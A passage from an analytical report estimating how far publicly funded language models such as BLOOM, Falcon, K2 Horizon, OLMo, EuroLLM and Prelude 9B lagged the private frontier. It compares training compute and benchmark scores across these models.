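Meta's OPT-175B is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on whether public hardware held BLOOM back. Meta released it in May 2022, two months before BLOOM, and it had almost the same number of parameters and no instruction tuning. The two runs also seem to have been of similar size. Training took an estimated 324 megawatt-hours of electricity for OPT and 433 for BLOOM. (GPT-3 took 1,287, mostly because its hardware was older and less efficient, so energy is only a fair guide to compute between machines of the same generation.)

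In the Stanford ranking, OPT came fourth and BLOOM tenth. The two models were closer in BigScience's own comparison, which used five different prompts for each task in a subset of SuperGLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks. BLOOM was generally behind OPT when the prompt contained no examples. With one example, it was ahead on four tasks and level on the others. However, both models' average scores were close to chance on most of these tasks, so BLOOM's lead means little. I find the Stanford result more informative because it covers more tasks and most of the leading models scored well above chance on them.

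OPT was therefore probably somewhat better in English. One likely reason is that its training text was mostly English, while less than a third of BLOOM's was. BLOOM did better than OPT at summarizing articles in several languages.

An engineering decision may also have reduced BLOOM's accuracy. In trials with a 104-billion-parameter model, the team had found that an extra processing step near the model's input made training more stable. In separate tests on models with only 1.3 billion parameters, the step hurt performance on tasks given without examples. The team kept it in the final model to guard against instability, but later suggested that a change of number format might have made it unnecessary.

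Neither of these reasons has much to do with who owned the computer. OPT, which had all of Meta's resources behind it, was also far behind text-davinci-002. On one set of reasoning problems in ordinary English, text-davinci-002 scored 65 percent and OPT, the next best text model, scored 29 percent. Any untuned model of GPT-3's size would therefore have had most of the gap that BLOOM had to the best model OpenAI offered in 2022.

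However, Meta built OPT to roughly match GPT-3, so the comparison doesn't show what Meta could have done if it had wanted to compete with PaLM. BigScience didn't have that option, because it was already using all of Jean Zay's A100s.

### What BLOOMZ added

BLOOM was a base model, and it was often useless to someone who just typed in a request. *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation* (2023) reports a trial in which several models were asked to write text under constraints, such as numerical limits on its structure. BLOOM's output was degenerate 71 percent of the time (for example, it just repeated the prompt), compared with 53 percent for OPT and zero for text-davinci-002. The trial used only a handful of prompts and the settings differed slightly between models, but the contrast is too large to be an accident.

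BigScience dealt with this later in 2022 by fine-tuning BLOOM into a model called BLOOMZ. The team rewrote 83 existing datasets, covering 46 languages and 16 kinds of task, as instructions with correct answers. Performance levelled off after 1 to 6 billion tokens of fine-tuning, a tiny fraction of the number used in pretraining.

This small addition greatly improved performance on some tasks. Without examples in the prompt, BLOOM had scored close to chance at judging whether one sentence follows from another and at working out what a pronoun refers to. BLOOMZ did significantly better on both, in languages including Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, although it had not seen either task in fine-tuning. But its HumanEval score fell from 15.5 to 12.1 percent, which the team thought was because the fine-tuning data contained very little plain code-writing.

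BLOOMZ probably closed only part of the gap with text-davinci-002. BigScience had tuned it on academic datasets with fixed answers, while OpenAI and Anthropic used people's feedback on their models' responses. Stanford's first round of tests left out BLOOMZ but included T0++, an earlier and much smaller BigScience model made by a similar method, which came 22nd in accuracy. That rank isn't a fair guide to BLOOMZ, because BigScience had designed T0++ to work without examples and the tests supplied five.

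### How many months behind?

GPT-3 came out 26 months before BLOOM, and it is the natural reference point for most estimates of the lag:

| Measure | Comparison | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | GPT-3 had used four-fifths as much; TNLG v2 had used more | 9 to 26 months |
| English accuracy in the Stanford tests | Slightly below GPT-3 | Just over 26 months |
| Robustness and fairness in the Stanford tests | Slightly above GPT-3 | Under 26 months |
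| MMLU | 12 points below GPT-3 | Well over 26 months |

The compute estimate is wide because GPT-3 used slightly less compute than BLOOM, and the first private model that clearly used more was probably TNLG v2, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021. A compute comparison also counts all of BLOOM's training, including training on languages that English tests don't measure, but barely reflects OpenAI's instruction tuning, which took little compute. BLOOM can therefore look nine months behind on compute and more than two years behind on accuracy.

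The accuracy lags are long partly because private models had improved so slowly. Liang and colleagues tracked the best score on each task over time and found that most of the improvement after GPT-3 did not come until Anthropic's model in December 2021, about 18 months later. When progress is that slow, scoring slightly below a model adds many months to the lag.

The same standstill made it unusually easy to qualify as near-frontier. BLOOM only had to match the best model released by July 2021, which was still GPT-3. It came close on the Stanford tests but fell well short on MMLU, so I would call it a narrow miss. If BLOOM had come out eight months later, it would have had to match text-davinci-002 and would have fallen far short.

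## How close did Abu Dhabi's Falcon models come?

BigScience had every A100 in a national supercomputer but still used far less compute than Google had used for PaLM. The Falcon models show how much closer a government could get by paying for a lot more hardware. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-40B (40 billion parameters) in May 2023 and Falcon-180B (180 billion) that September. TII is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). It trained the models on GPUs rented from Amazon rather than on a public supercomputer, so Falcon is a test only of what state money can achieve.

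### Renting instead of sharing

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* says the developers chose the cloud over a dedicated supercomputer because it was more cost-efficient. They started work on their training software in August 2022 and began training in December. Falcon-40B ran on 384 A100s, the same number as BLOOM. Falcon-180B ran on up to 4,096, more than Germany's JUWELS Booster had.

Falcon-180B was far too big for one GPU. During training, each parameter takes up 20 bytes of memory. Four of them hold the parameter and its latest correction, and the other 16 hold the optimizer's records, which determine how far to adjust the parameter next. One copy of the model therefore needed 3,600 gigabytes. TII ran 64 copies side by side on different text, each spread over 64 GPUs. But it had rented the cheaper 40-gigabyte version of the A100, so each group of 64 had only 2,560 gigabytes.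 The developers solved this by splitting the optimizer's records among the 64 copies instead of storing them in full in every one:

memory per parameter = 4 + 16/64 = 4.25 bytes

That cut the requirement to 765 gigabytes per copy and left room for the intermediate results of the calculation.

Amazon's network was also slower than a good supercomputer's, giving each GPU 50 gigabits per second, compared with 200 in the best clusters of the time. The developers found that this had only a limited effect on overall speed. Amazon didn't tell customers how its machines were connected, so the team measured the speed between them and put the parts of the model that exchanged the most data close together. The team got a new, anonymous set of machines after every restart, so it couldn't keep a list of faulty ones and had to test for bad chips again.

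TII still completed a run far larger than BLOOM's. By renting computing power, it avoided the queues and time limits of a shared machine but faced other engineering problems, which a team with enough money and skill could solve.

### Five trillion tokens from the web

TII avoided BigScience's shortage of text by building RefinedWeb, a dataset of about five trillion English tokens taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

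The team first removed pages from a list of adult sites, extracted the main text from the rest and identified its language. About 48 percent of the documents were in English. The team then used simple rules to remove documents with too much repetition or other signs of poor quality, which left 23 percent of the original archive. Finally, it deleted near-identical documents and passages that appeared word for word elsewhere, which left about 12 percent. The processing used up to 20,000 ordinary processor cores and almost no GPUs, and the team considered its cost trivial compared with that of training.

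In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo and colleagues (2023) trained small models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on several datasets. Models trained only on RefinedWeb, a dataset of web text, matched GPT-3 models, though many researchers believed at the time that a good model needed hand-picked sources such as books and scientific papers. Earlier open models had consistently done worse than models trained on private curated collections. A public project could therefore get enough good text from the web, without buying it or having OpenAI's private collection.

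Falcon's final training data was about 84 percent web text, with smaller amounts of books, online conversations, technical writing and code. Only 8 percent of the data was multilingual, with a focus on European languages, so the first Falcon models were mainly English models even though they were developed in Abu Dhabi. This makes English benchmarks a fairer test of Falcon than of BLOOM, whose weak results the Falcon team blamed partly on its heavily multilingual training data.

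Falcon-40B already showed how much a model could gain from better text and a better ratio of text to parameters. Its training took about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, three-fifths as many as BLOOM's, but it beat GPT-3 on the average of six language tests.

### Ten times BLOOM's compute

TII trained Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the six-times rule gives:

6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

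The developers report using 43,500 petaflop-days of compute. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the two figures agree.

Training Falcon-180B took almost ten times the compute used for BLOOM and one and a half times that used for PaLM. BLOOM's 384 GPUs would have needed about three years to do it at the speed BigScience achieved. Falcon-180B's size and training data were also well balanced, at 19 training tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that the Chinchilla study recommended.

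But by then the frontier had moved to GPT-4, which had come out six months earlier. Falcon-180B used about 18 percent of the compute in Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4, though that estimate is uncertain and the true share could be anywhere from 9 to 46 percent. The Falcon team believed that GPT-4 had used four to five times as much compute as Falcon-180B, which would make the share 20 to 25 percent.

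BLOOM had used about 15 percent as much compute as PaLM. Fourteen months later, TII used about ten times as much compute as BigScience had, but this was still a similar fraction of what the leading private developer had used.

### Was it one of the three best models?

The developers called Falcon-180B "one of the three best language models in the world", along with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. They based this partly on a comparison with the scores OpenAI had published for its own models. These are the results in percent:

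| Test | GPT-3.5 | Falcon-180B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 85.5 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 81.6 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 85.2 | 87.8 | 96.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 70.0 | 70.6 | 86.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 48.1 | 35.4 | 67.0 |

Falcon-180B nearly matched GPT-4 on one test of common sense, but on MMLU it was barely ahead of GPT-3.5 and 16 points behind GPT-4. It was well behind GPT-3.5 at programming. The developers thought its MMLU score suffered because web text is less technical than the questions. Only 3 percent of the training data was code, because their code collection was small when training started, and they recommended using much more in future models.

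Falcon-180B's average score across a set of language tasks was 99.5 percent of PaLM-2 Large's, but the original PaLM, which was more than a year older, reached 94.4 percent on the same measure. The tasks hardly separated the models, so a small difference in average score could reflect a large difference in ability.

Some scores also depended heavily on how the team wrote the prompts. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Falcon-180B scored 47.6 percent when the prompt left out the possible answers and 76.4 percent when it listed them. In a table, the developers compared the higher score with 60.2 percent for Meta's Llama 2-70B, a figure they took from Meta's paper. That 16-point lead probably reflects the prompts more than the models. The developers did explain their choice and publish their prompts.

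Falcon-180B also led Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard for pretrained models when it came out, as Falcon-40B had before it. The leaderboard ranked only models that anyone could download, so leading it was not evidence that Falcon-180B was close to GPT-4.

Epoch AI's combined index, the ECI, covers a wider range of tests and puts Falcon-180B lower:

| Model | Developer | Released in 2023 | ECI, with 90% interval |
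|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| Claude Instant | Anthropic | August | 121.1 (114.5–123.8) |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July | 119.5 (113.4–123.8) |
| Stable Beluga 2 | Stability AI | July | 116.8 (110.1–120.2) |
| PaLM-2 Large | Google | May | 114.7 (106.0–127.1) |
| Llama 2-70B | Meta | July | 113.6 (106.0–117.5) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | June | 113.0 (105.1–117.6) |
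| Mistral 7B | Mistral AI | Late September | 111.8 (103.8–115.7) |
| Falcon-180B | TII | Early September | 111.7 (103.6–118.6) |

Seven models released before Falcon-180B had higher central scores. Two of them were Anthropic's, which Falcon's developers had left out of their main comparisons. Most of the intervals overlap so much that the exact order means little, but GPT-4's interval is entirely above Falcon's.

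The table is somewhat unfair to Falcon-180B because it compares a base model with finished assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama 2-70B is a better match, since Epoch AI's data also uses its base version. Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, using 8.4 × 10²³ operations, less than a quarter of the compute used for Falcon-180B. The two models still performed about equally well. Falcon was slightly ahead on MMLU and programming in TII's own tests. It was well behind on GSM8K, the school maths test, in Epoch AI's earlier data, scoring 54 percent to Llama's 70, although those scores may come from different evaluators with different settings.

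Falcon-180B compares even less favorably with Mistral 7B, which the French start-up Mistral AI released three weeks later. Mistral 7B had about the same index score and the same GSM8K score with one twenty-fifth of the parameters, so it was far cheaper to run.

The developers had little time to learn from others. They did most of their research before training started in December 2022, and fixed the mixture of text before they had finished processing it. A shortage of compute probably explains much of the gap with GPT-4, but it can't explain why Meta's models did as well as Falcon with much less. Differences in data and experience are more likely reasons.

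TII also did little post-training, releasing only lightly tuned chat versions. One of its experiments suggests why good post-training was hard for a public developer. The team fine-tuned Falcon-40B on several datasets and asked 15 people to rate the answers to 250 prompts. The version tuned on FLAN, a collection of academic tasks rewritten as instructions, scored highest on the language benchmark SuperGLUE, but the raters liked it least. BigScience had made BLOOMZ in much the same way as this FLAN version. Human ratings were a better guide to what users wanted but more expensive to collect than benchmark scores.

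### Six months behind, or eighteen?

GPT-4, released 176 days before Falcon-180B, is the first closed model in Epoch AI's standard table to reach Falcon-180B's level. The table starts in 2023, so the lag was at least about six months.

In the extended index, GPT-3.5 had passed Falcon's level by March 2022, which suggests a lag of almost 18 months. This estimate is rough because GPT-3.5's score is so uncertain.

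To count as near-frontier, Falcon-180B had to match GPT-3.5, the best model released by September 2022. Falcon-180B fell about seven points short if GPT-3.5's score of 118.6 is accurate. But the later GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 113, and Falcon beat GPT-3.5 on four of the five tests in the developers' comparison. Falcon-180B was borderline, more likely a narrow miss than a pass.

Falcon still came closer than BLOOM, which was more than two years behind on English accuracy. Access to thousands of GPUs and a better training recipe both evidently helped, since Falcon-40B had already beaten GPT-3 with less compute than BLOOM used. The Falcon and BLOOM runs also differed in language, date and staff, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the improvement came from renting GPUs instead of sharing a public supercomputer.

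### Smaller models after 2023

TII didn't follow Falcon-180B with a larger model. The next one, Falcon 2, came out in May 2024 and had 11 billion parameters. This table compares each scored Falcon model with the best model available when it was released:

| Falcon model | Released | ECI | Best model at the time | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | April 2023 | 94.3 | GPT-4 (126.2) | 32 |
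| Falcon-40B | May 2023 | 103.9 | GPT-4 (126.2) | 22 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 111.7 | GPT-4 (126.2) | 14 |
| Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | 109.1 | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6) | 19 |

Falcon 2 did well for its size compared with Falcon-180B, which had sixteen times as many parameters but scored less than three points higher. It did less well against its contemporaries. Meta's Llama 3-8B, released three weeks earlier, scored 116.3, and Microsoft's phi-3-mini scored 117.0 with only 3.8 billion parameters. Falcon 2 was at least 14 months behind the frontier. It scored 17 points below GPT-4, which it would have had to match to be near-frontier.

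The next releases were also modest in size. Falcon 3, released in December 2024, went up to 10 billion parameters. The Falcon-H1 family of 2025 ranged from half a billion to 34 billion.

By then, TII was trying to make models cheaper to run. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes each layer of Falcon-H1 as having two parallel branches. One uses attention, the standard method of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. The other is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of fixed size and so needs less memory for long texts. In 2023, the Falcon developers had avoided state-space models because nobody had shown that they worked at large scale. Their later use of these models fits a shift from building the biggest model they could to making models more efficient.

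In October 2026, TII released Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model. It is designed to understand the Emirati dialect's vocabulary, expressions and cultural context, according to Aletihad's *"الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). A specialized model of that size isn't meant to match Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 Pro, and comparing their general scores would show little about how well it understands Emirati.

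The Falcon models after Falcon 2 have no ECI scores, so their lag cannot be quantified. But there is no sign that TII has tried to return to the frontier since 2023.

### Jais, K2 and the strongest rival to Falcon

A second group of model developers in Abu Dhabi is based at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the emirate's government founded. The group often works with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company partly owned by a state fund, and Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips.

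Their first well-known model was Jais, an Arabic and English model from August 2023. It had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 395 billion tokens using Condor Galaxy 1, a machine Cerebras had built for G42. That comes to about 3 × 10²² operations, less than one percent of the compute used to train Falcon-180B. Jais was meant to serve Arabic speakers better and is not a serious candidate for the model that came closest to the frontier.

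MBZUAI (2025) made the bolder claim that K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, outperformed models twenty times its size. But MBZUAI built this first version by adapting Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B, so much of its ability came from a private company's pretraining. Its successor, K2 Think V2, has 70 billion parameters and uses a base model trained by the university's own Institute of Foundation Models, according to MBZUAI (2026).

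The institute released K2 Horizon, a family of six models, in September 2026. According to Cornelißen's *K2 Horizon* (2026), the institute was founded only in May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for each token.

*K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) reports that four of the six models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. If the largest was one of them, its pretraining took 6 × 23 billion × 22 trillion, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴, operations. That is slightly less than TII used for Falcon-180B three years earlier, and about 5 percent of the estimate for GPT-5, a model that was already a year old. The institute probably trained the model on commercial hardware, so it doesn't count as evidence about public supercomputers either.

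K2 Horizon is much more capable than Falcon-180B, but the frontier is also much higher. It scored 47 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). In the same week, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 and was only third. K2 Horizon wasn't the best open model either. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives a score of 57 for Kimi K3, a Chinese model released that July. (A page from Artificial Analysis, *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, lists K2 Horizon at 31, probably because the company has since switched to harder tests.)

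To be near-frontier, K2 Horizon would have had to match GPT-5, the best model of August 2025. Its score of 47 on the Intelligence Index can't show whether it did, because K2 Horizon has no ECI score and the two scales are different. The claim that Falcon-180B is the closest a state-funded model has come to the frontier is therefore only partly supported, even before considering the state programmes of other Asian countries. Falcon-180B came closer than any other Falcon model, and it probably used a larger fraction of the frontier's compute than K2 Horizon did. But if K2 Horizon is as good as GPT-5, it was about a year behind the frontier, which could be closer than Falcon-180B ever was.

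## How close have the European Union's shared supercomputers come?

Most public projects in Europe have used supercomputers that states own and many researchers share, whereas Abu Dhabi trained Falcon on thousands of rented GPUs. Since early 2024, teams have trained at least half a dozen language models from scratch on the shared supercomputers. None used much more compute than BLOOM did in 2022, although the compute used to train the best private models grew more than twentyfold between PaLM and GPT-5.

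This table lists the main models by date. The operation counts come from the six-times rule, and the last column gives the best private model available at the time, with its ECI score.

| Model | Machine | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Released | Best private model then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | LUMI, and a commercial cluster | 7 billion | 2.46 trillion | 1.0 × 10²³ | February 2024 | GPT-4 (126.2) |
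| Poro 34B | LUMI | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ | Early 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) |
| Teuken-7B, first version | JUWELS Booster | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | Late 2024 | o1-mini (136.6) |
| EuroLLM-9B | MareNostrum 5 | 9.2 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | December 2024 | o1-mini (136.6) |
| TildeOpen | LUMI | 30 billion | About 2 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ | September 2025 | GPT-5 (150) |
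| EuroLLM-22B | Probably MareNostrum 5 | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ | About December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) |
| Prelude 9B | Leonardo | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (no figure yet) |

BLOOM took about 15 percent as much compute as PaLM. OLMo 7B took about half a percent of GPT-4's estimated compute, and EuroLLM-22B and Prelude each took about 0.8 percent of GPT-5's. Those estimates could be off by a factor of two or three, but every European run would still be far below BLOOM's share.

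### One model on two clusters

OLMo 7B is the best available test of whether public hardware itself makes a model worse. *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes training it twice, once on LUMI with up to 1,024 AMD GPUs and once on a commercial cluster from MosaicML with 216 Nvidia A100s. Both runs went through the training text in the same order, so they differed mainly in hardware and slightly in how much text each machine processed at a time. After 2 trillion tokens, the two models got nearly identical scores.

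This makes it unlikely that LUMI's AMD chips or its software lowered the quality of the models trained there. But the comparison covers only the quality of the result, not the time each team lost to queues and breakdowns. The run was also small. At the efficiency BigScience achieved with BLOOM, 216 A100s would have trained the 7-billion-parameter model in about 55 days. A run of that size wouldn't reveal problems that appear only when thousands of chips have to work together for months.

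OLMo did well against open models of its size, averaging 69.3 percent on eight tests of common sense and basic science, compared with 70.5 for Meta's Llama 2-7B and 70.3 for Falcon-7B. These tests don't separate models well, though, since even StableLM, with 1.6 billion parameters, averaged 66.5.

The gap with private models is much clearer on the MMLU exam, where OLMo scored 28.3 percent as a base model and 47.3 percent after fine-tuning, while GPT-4 had scored 86.4 percent. DeepMind's Gopher had reached 60 percent in December 2021, so even after fine-tuning, OLMo was more than two years behind the frontier on this test.

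The Allen Institute trained its later models elsewhere, with OLMo 2 on commercial clusters from Cirrascale and Google Cloud, and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on 1,024 Nvidia H100s, apparently also in a commercial cluster. That OLMo 3 model trained on about 6 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice as many as any model in the table. An updated version, OLMo 3.1, scored 80.1 percent on MMLU in the EuroLLM team's tests, well ahead of every fully open European model the team tried.

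The institute also had two more years of experience, much better training data and more compute, so the commercial hardware does not explain all of this improvement. Still, the best-known developer to try a EuroHPC machine did its most successful work after leaving it.

### Poro and Viking

The University of Turku and the company Silo AI, both Finnish, developed Poro 34B together. They trained it on 128 LUMI nodes with a total of 512 GPUs, half as many as OLMo's largest configuration. The run took twice as much compute as OLMo's and about half as much as BLOOM's.

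The developers found that Poro was much better at Finnish than earlier open models. For English and programming, *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* claims only that the model is competitive with open models of similar size, a class that does not include Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4.

The same group then trained the Viking models for the Nordic languages, also on LUMI. The largest has 33 billion parameters, and the developers planned to train it on 2 trillion tokens. That would take 4.0 × 10²³ operations, about as many as BLOOM took.

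Poro's developers stopped training from scratch in 2025. To make Poro 2, they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models on roughly 165 billion more tokens, including a large amount of Finnish. Meta had already used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train the 70-billion-parameter version. The Finnish team added about 7 × 10²², about 1 percent of Meta's total.

Poro 2 started from Llama, which Meta had already trained with about sixteen times the compute used for the largest Viking model. That is a sensible choice for someone who needs a good Finnish assistant, but it means Poro 2's general ability is mostly evidence of what Meta's computers can do.

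### Three models for European languages

The German-led Teuken project used JUWELS Booster, a national machine rather than a EuroHPC one. In October 2024, Ali and colleagues reported training on 4 trillion tokens. They later extended this to 6 trillion, which raises the compute to 2.5 × 10²³ operations. They base their claim of strong performance on translations of three tests (ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA) into European languages. The relevant comparison was again with open models of around 7 billion parameters.

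EuroLLM-9B followed on 9 December 2024. Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025) report in *EuroLLM-9B* that they trained it on 400 H100s of MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, less than a tenth of the machine's GPUs. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed, the run took about 16 days of computing. By comparison, BigScience had used every A100 in Jean Zay for almost four months.

Martins and colleagues called EuroLLM-9B the most capable open European-made model of its size at its release. They did not claim that it matched the best American or Chinese ones, and the team's later tests show that it didn't:

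| Test | EuroLLM-9B, original version | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 57.5 | 68.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.3 | 63.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 35.4 | 59.3 |
| FLORES (translation, EU languages) | 88.8 | 83.6 |

Llama 3.1-8B was almost five months older and slightly smaller than EuroLLM-9B, and it was far from Meta's best model. Of the four tests in the table, EuroLLM-9B led only in translation, which was one of the project's main goals. It also led on some tests outside the table. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 47.2 percent to Llama's 44.0 in English, and 55.5 to 37.7 in EU languages.

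TildeOpen, from the Latvian language technology company Tilde, was a larger attempt on LUMI. Tilde won 2 million GPU-hours in a European Commission competition in 2024, according to the LUMI website. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the model, which covers 34 European languages, compares well with other multilingual models.

The LUMI website lists efficiency gains for TildeOpen, such as "+24% vs GPT-4o" for Latvian. These figures probably don't measure the quality of the model's answers. For Polish, the gains are 36 percent over Mistral, 28 percent over Llama 3 and 16 percent over GPT-4o. Mistral's original model had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, Llama 3 has about 128,000 and GPT-4o has about 200,000. A larger vocabulary lets a model split the same text into fewer tokens, so we would expect the gains to shrink in this order if LUMI was comparing token counts. Using fewer tokens makes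 a model cheaper to run in Latvian but doesn't make it as capable as GPT-4o.

### What EuroLLM-22B was competitive with

EuroLLM-22B, finished around the end of 2025, is the strongest of these models with published scores for a finished assistant. *EuroLLM-22B* describes its results as competitive with models of comparable size, and the team deserves credit for publishing enough scores to check this. Here are some of them, in percent except for translation, which uses a quality score out of 100:

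| Test | EuroLLM-22B | OLMo 3.1-32B | Mistral 3.2-24B | Gemma 3-27B | Qwen 3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.8 | 80.1 | 77.3 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 26.8 | 36.0 | 47.5 | 47.6 | 54.7 |
| MATH-500 (competition-style maths) | 54.5 | 85.7 | 81.5 | 88.5 | 85.7 |
| HumanEval | 53.9 | 87.6 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| MMLU in EU languages | 65.6 | 68.2 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 79.9 |
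| FLORES (translation, EU languages) | 88.9 | 80.1 | 86.7 | 88.8 | 86.0 |

EuroLLM-22B is as good as any of them at translation. It comes last on everything else in the table, even when the questions are in EU languages, and its GPQA score is barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The description fits better among fully open European models, where EuroLLM-22B usually beats even the much larger Swiss model Apertus-70B. The report acknowledges that the best open-weight models are ahead.

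Mistral 3.2 is especially relevant because it comes from a French company. Whatever held EuroLLM back, it wasn't simply being in Europe.

Comparing models of the same size can also hide large differences in training. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, nine times as many as EuroLLM-22B. Training the 32-billion-parameter version therefore took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations, almost thirteen times EuroLLM-22B's total. The gap with OLMo 3.1 is harder to explain by compute, because OLMo 3.1 used only about twice as much as EuroLLM-22B but scored more than 30 points higher on both MATH-500 and HumanEval.

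Post-training probably explains part of that difference. The EuroLLM team improved its models by fine-tuning similar base models on a better and larger instruction set, with 10.6 million examples instead of about 2 million. This raised EuroLLM-9B's HumanEval score from 35.4 to 50.8 percent and EuroLLM-22B's from 43.1 to 53.9. Open-weight models from companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta generated many of the new answers, so the EuroLLM models benefited indirectly from private compute.

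The team also removed all the reasoning from the examples it collected. EuroLLM-22B therefore answers directly, although it came out more than a year after OpenAI's first reasoning models. To make the comparison fair, the team turned off reasoning in the other models too, so Qwen 3's scores are lower than they would be with reasoning on.

The scores OpenAI published for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 allow a rough estimate of the lag. EuroLLM-22B scores about the same as GPT-3.5 on MMLU and between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so EuroLLM-22B was probably 33 to 45 months behind. The prompts and scoring methods differed, but only a very large error would bring the lag down to a year.

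EuroLLM-22B was not near the frontier under the twelve-month rule either. At the end of 2025, a near-frontier model had to match at least o1-mini. OpenAI reported o1-mini scores of 60 percent on GPQA Diamond and 90 percent on MATH-500, both more than 30 points above EuroLLM-22B's.

### Soofi S and Olala

Two other European models came out before Prelude in 2026, and neither changes this assessment much. Soofi S, a 30-billion-parameter German model, appeared in July. It probably belongs with Falcon as a state-funded model trained on rented hardware, because the project had arranged to use more than 1,000 Nvidia GPUs in Deutsche Telekom's commercial data centre in Munich.

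The French cloud company OVHcloud used public supercomputers to train Olala mini, which it presented in November. Telecompaper's *OVHcloud moves up AI value chain with launch of first in-house LLM* reports that Jupiter, MeluXina and Jean Zay provided computing time worth about €7 million. The model's full name, Olala mini 7A1B, suggests that it has 7 billion parameters and uses only about 1 billion for each token. If so, training would take only 6 × 10²¹ operations per trillion tokens, and even a very long run would take less computation than BLOOM's.

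### Prelude 9B: BLOOM's compute again

OpenEuroLLM is the European Union's most direct attempt to build a family of open models on its own supercomputers. It has a budget of €37.4 million and 20 partners, including universities, companies and computing centres, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI, the company behind Poro, co-leads it.

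The consortium released its first official model, Prelude 9B, at the start of December 2026. (GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) dates the announcement to 2 December, and KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) dates the release to 3 December.) According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the team trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, a EuroHPC machine in Bologna.

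OpenEuroLLM also published the exact number of parameters, so the compute is easy to calculate:

6 × 9.095 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

That is only about 1.4 times BLOOM's compute, almost four and a half years later. Even this estimate is slightly too high, because about an eighth of Prelude's parameters form a table for looking up each incoming token, which takes almost no arithmetic. Leaving them out gives about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, or 1.2 times BLOOM's.

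Private companies had passed this level by October 2021, when Microsoft and Nvidia announced TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model trained on about 270 billion tokens using roughly 8.6 × 10²³ operations. BLOOM came out nine months after TNLG v2, and Prelude 62 months after it. By this measure, the largest European public runs have fallen more than four years further behind.

Leonardo could have supported a much larger run. Prelude used 1,024 of its nearly 14,000 GPUs, or about 7 percent. At BigScience's efficiency, the run would have taken those GPUs about two months. At the same efficiency, all of Leonardo could have performed about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, nearly twice as many as Falcon-180B's training took. But efficiency usually falls as a run grows, and the machine's other users would have had to wait.

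The consortium also used a lot of computing time to prepare text. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) reports using about 3.1 million GPU-hours on Leonardo just to translate English web pages with large translation models. The translated collection became one of the sources of Prelude's training data. Translating it probably took about twice as much time on Leonardo as training Prelude, since two months on 1,024 GPUs is about 1.5 million GPU-hours, although other projects can reuse the text.

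### Why the same compute bought a different model

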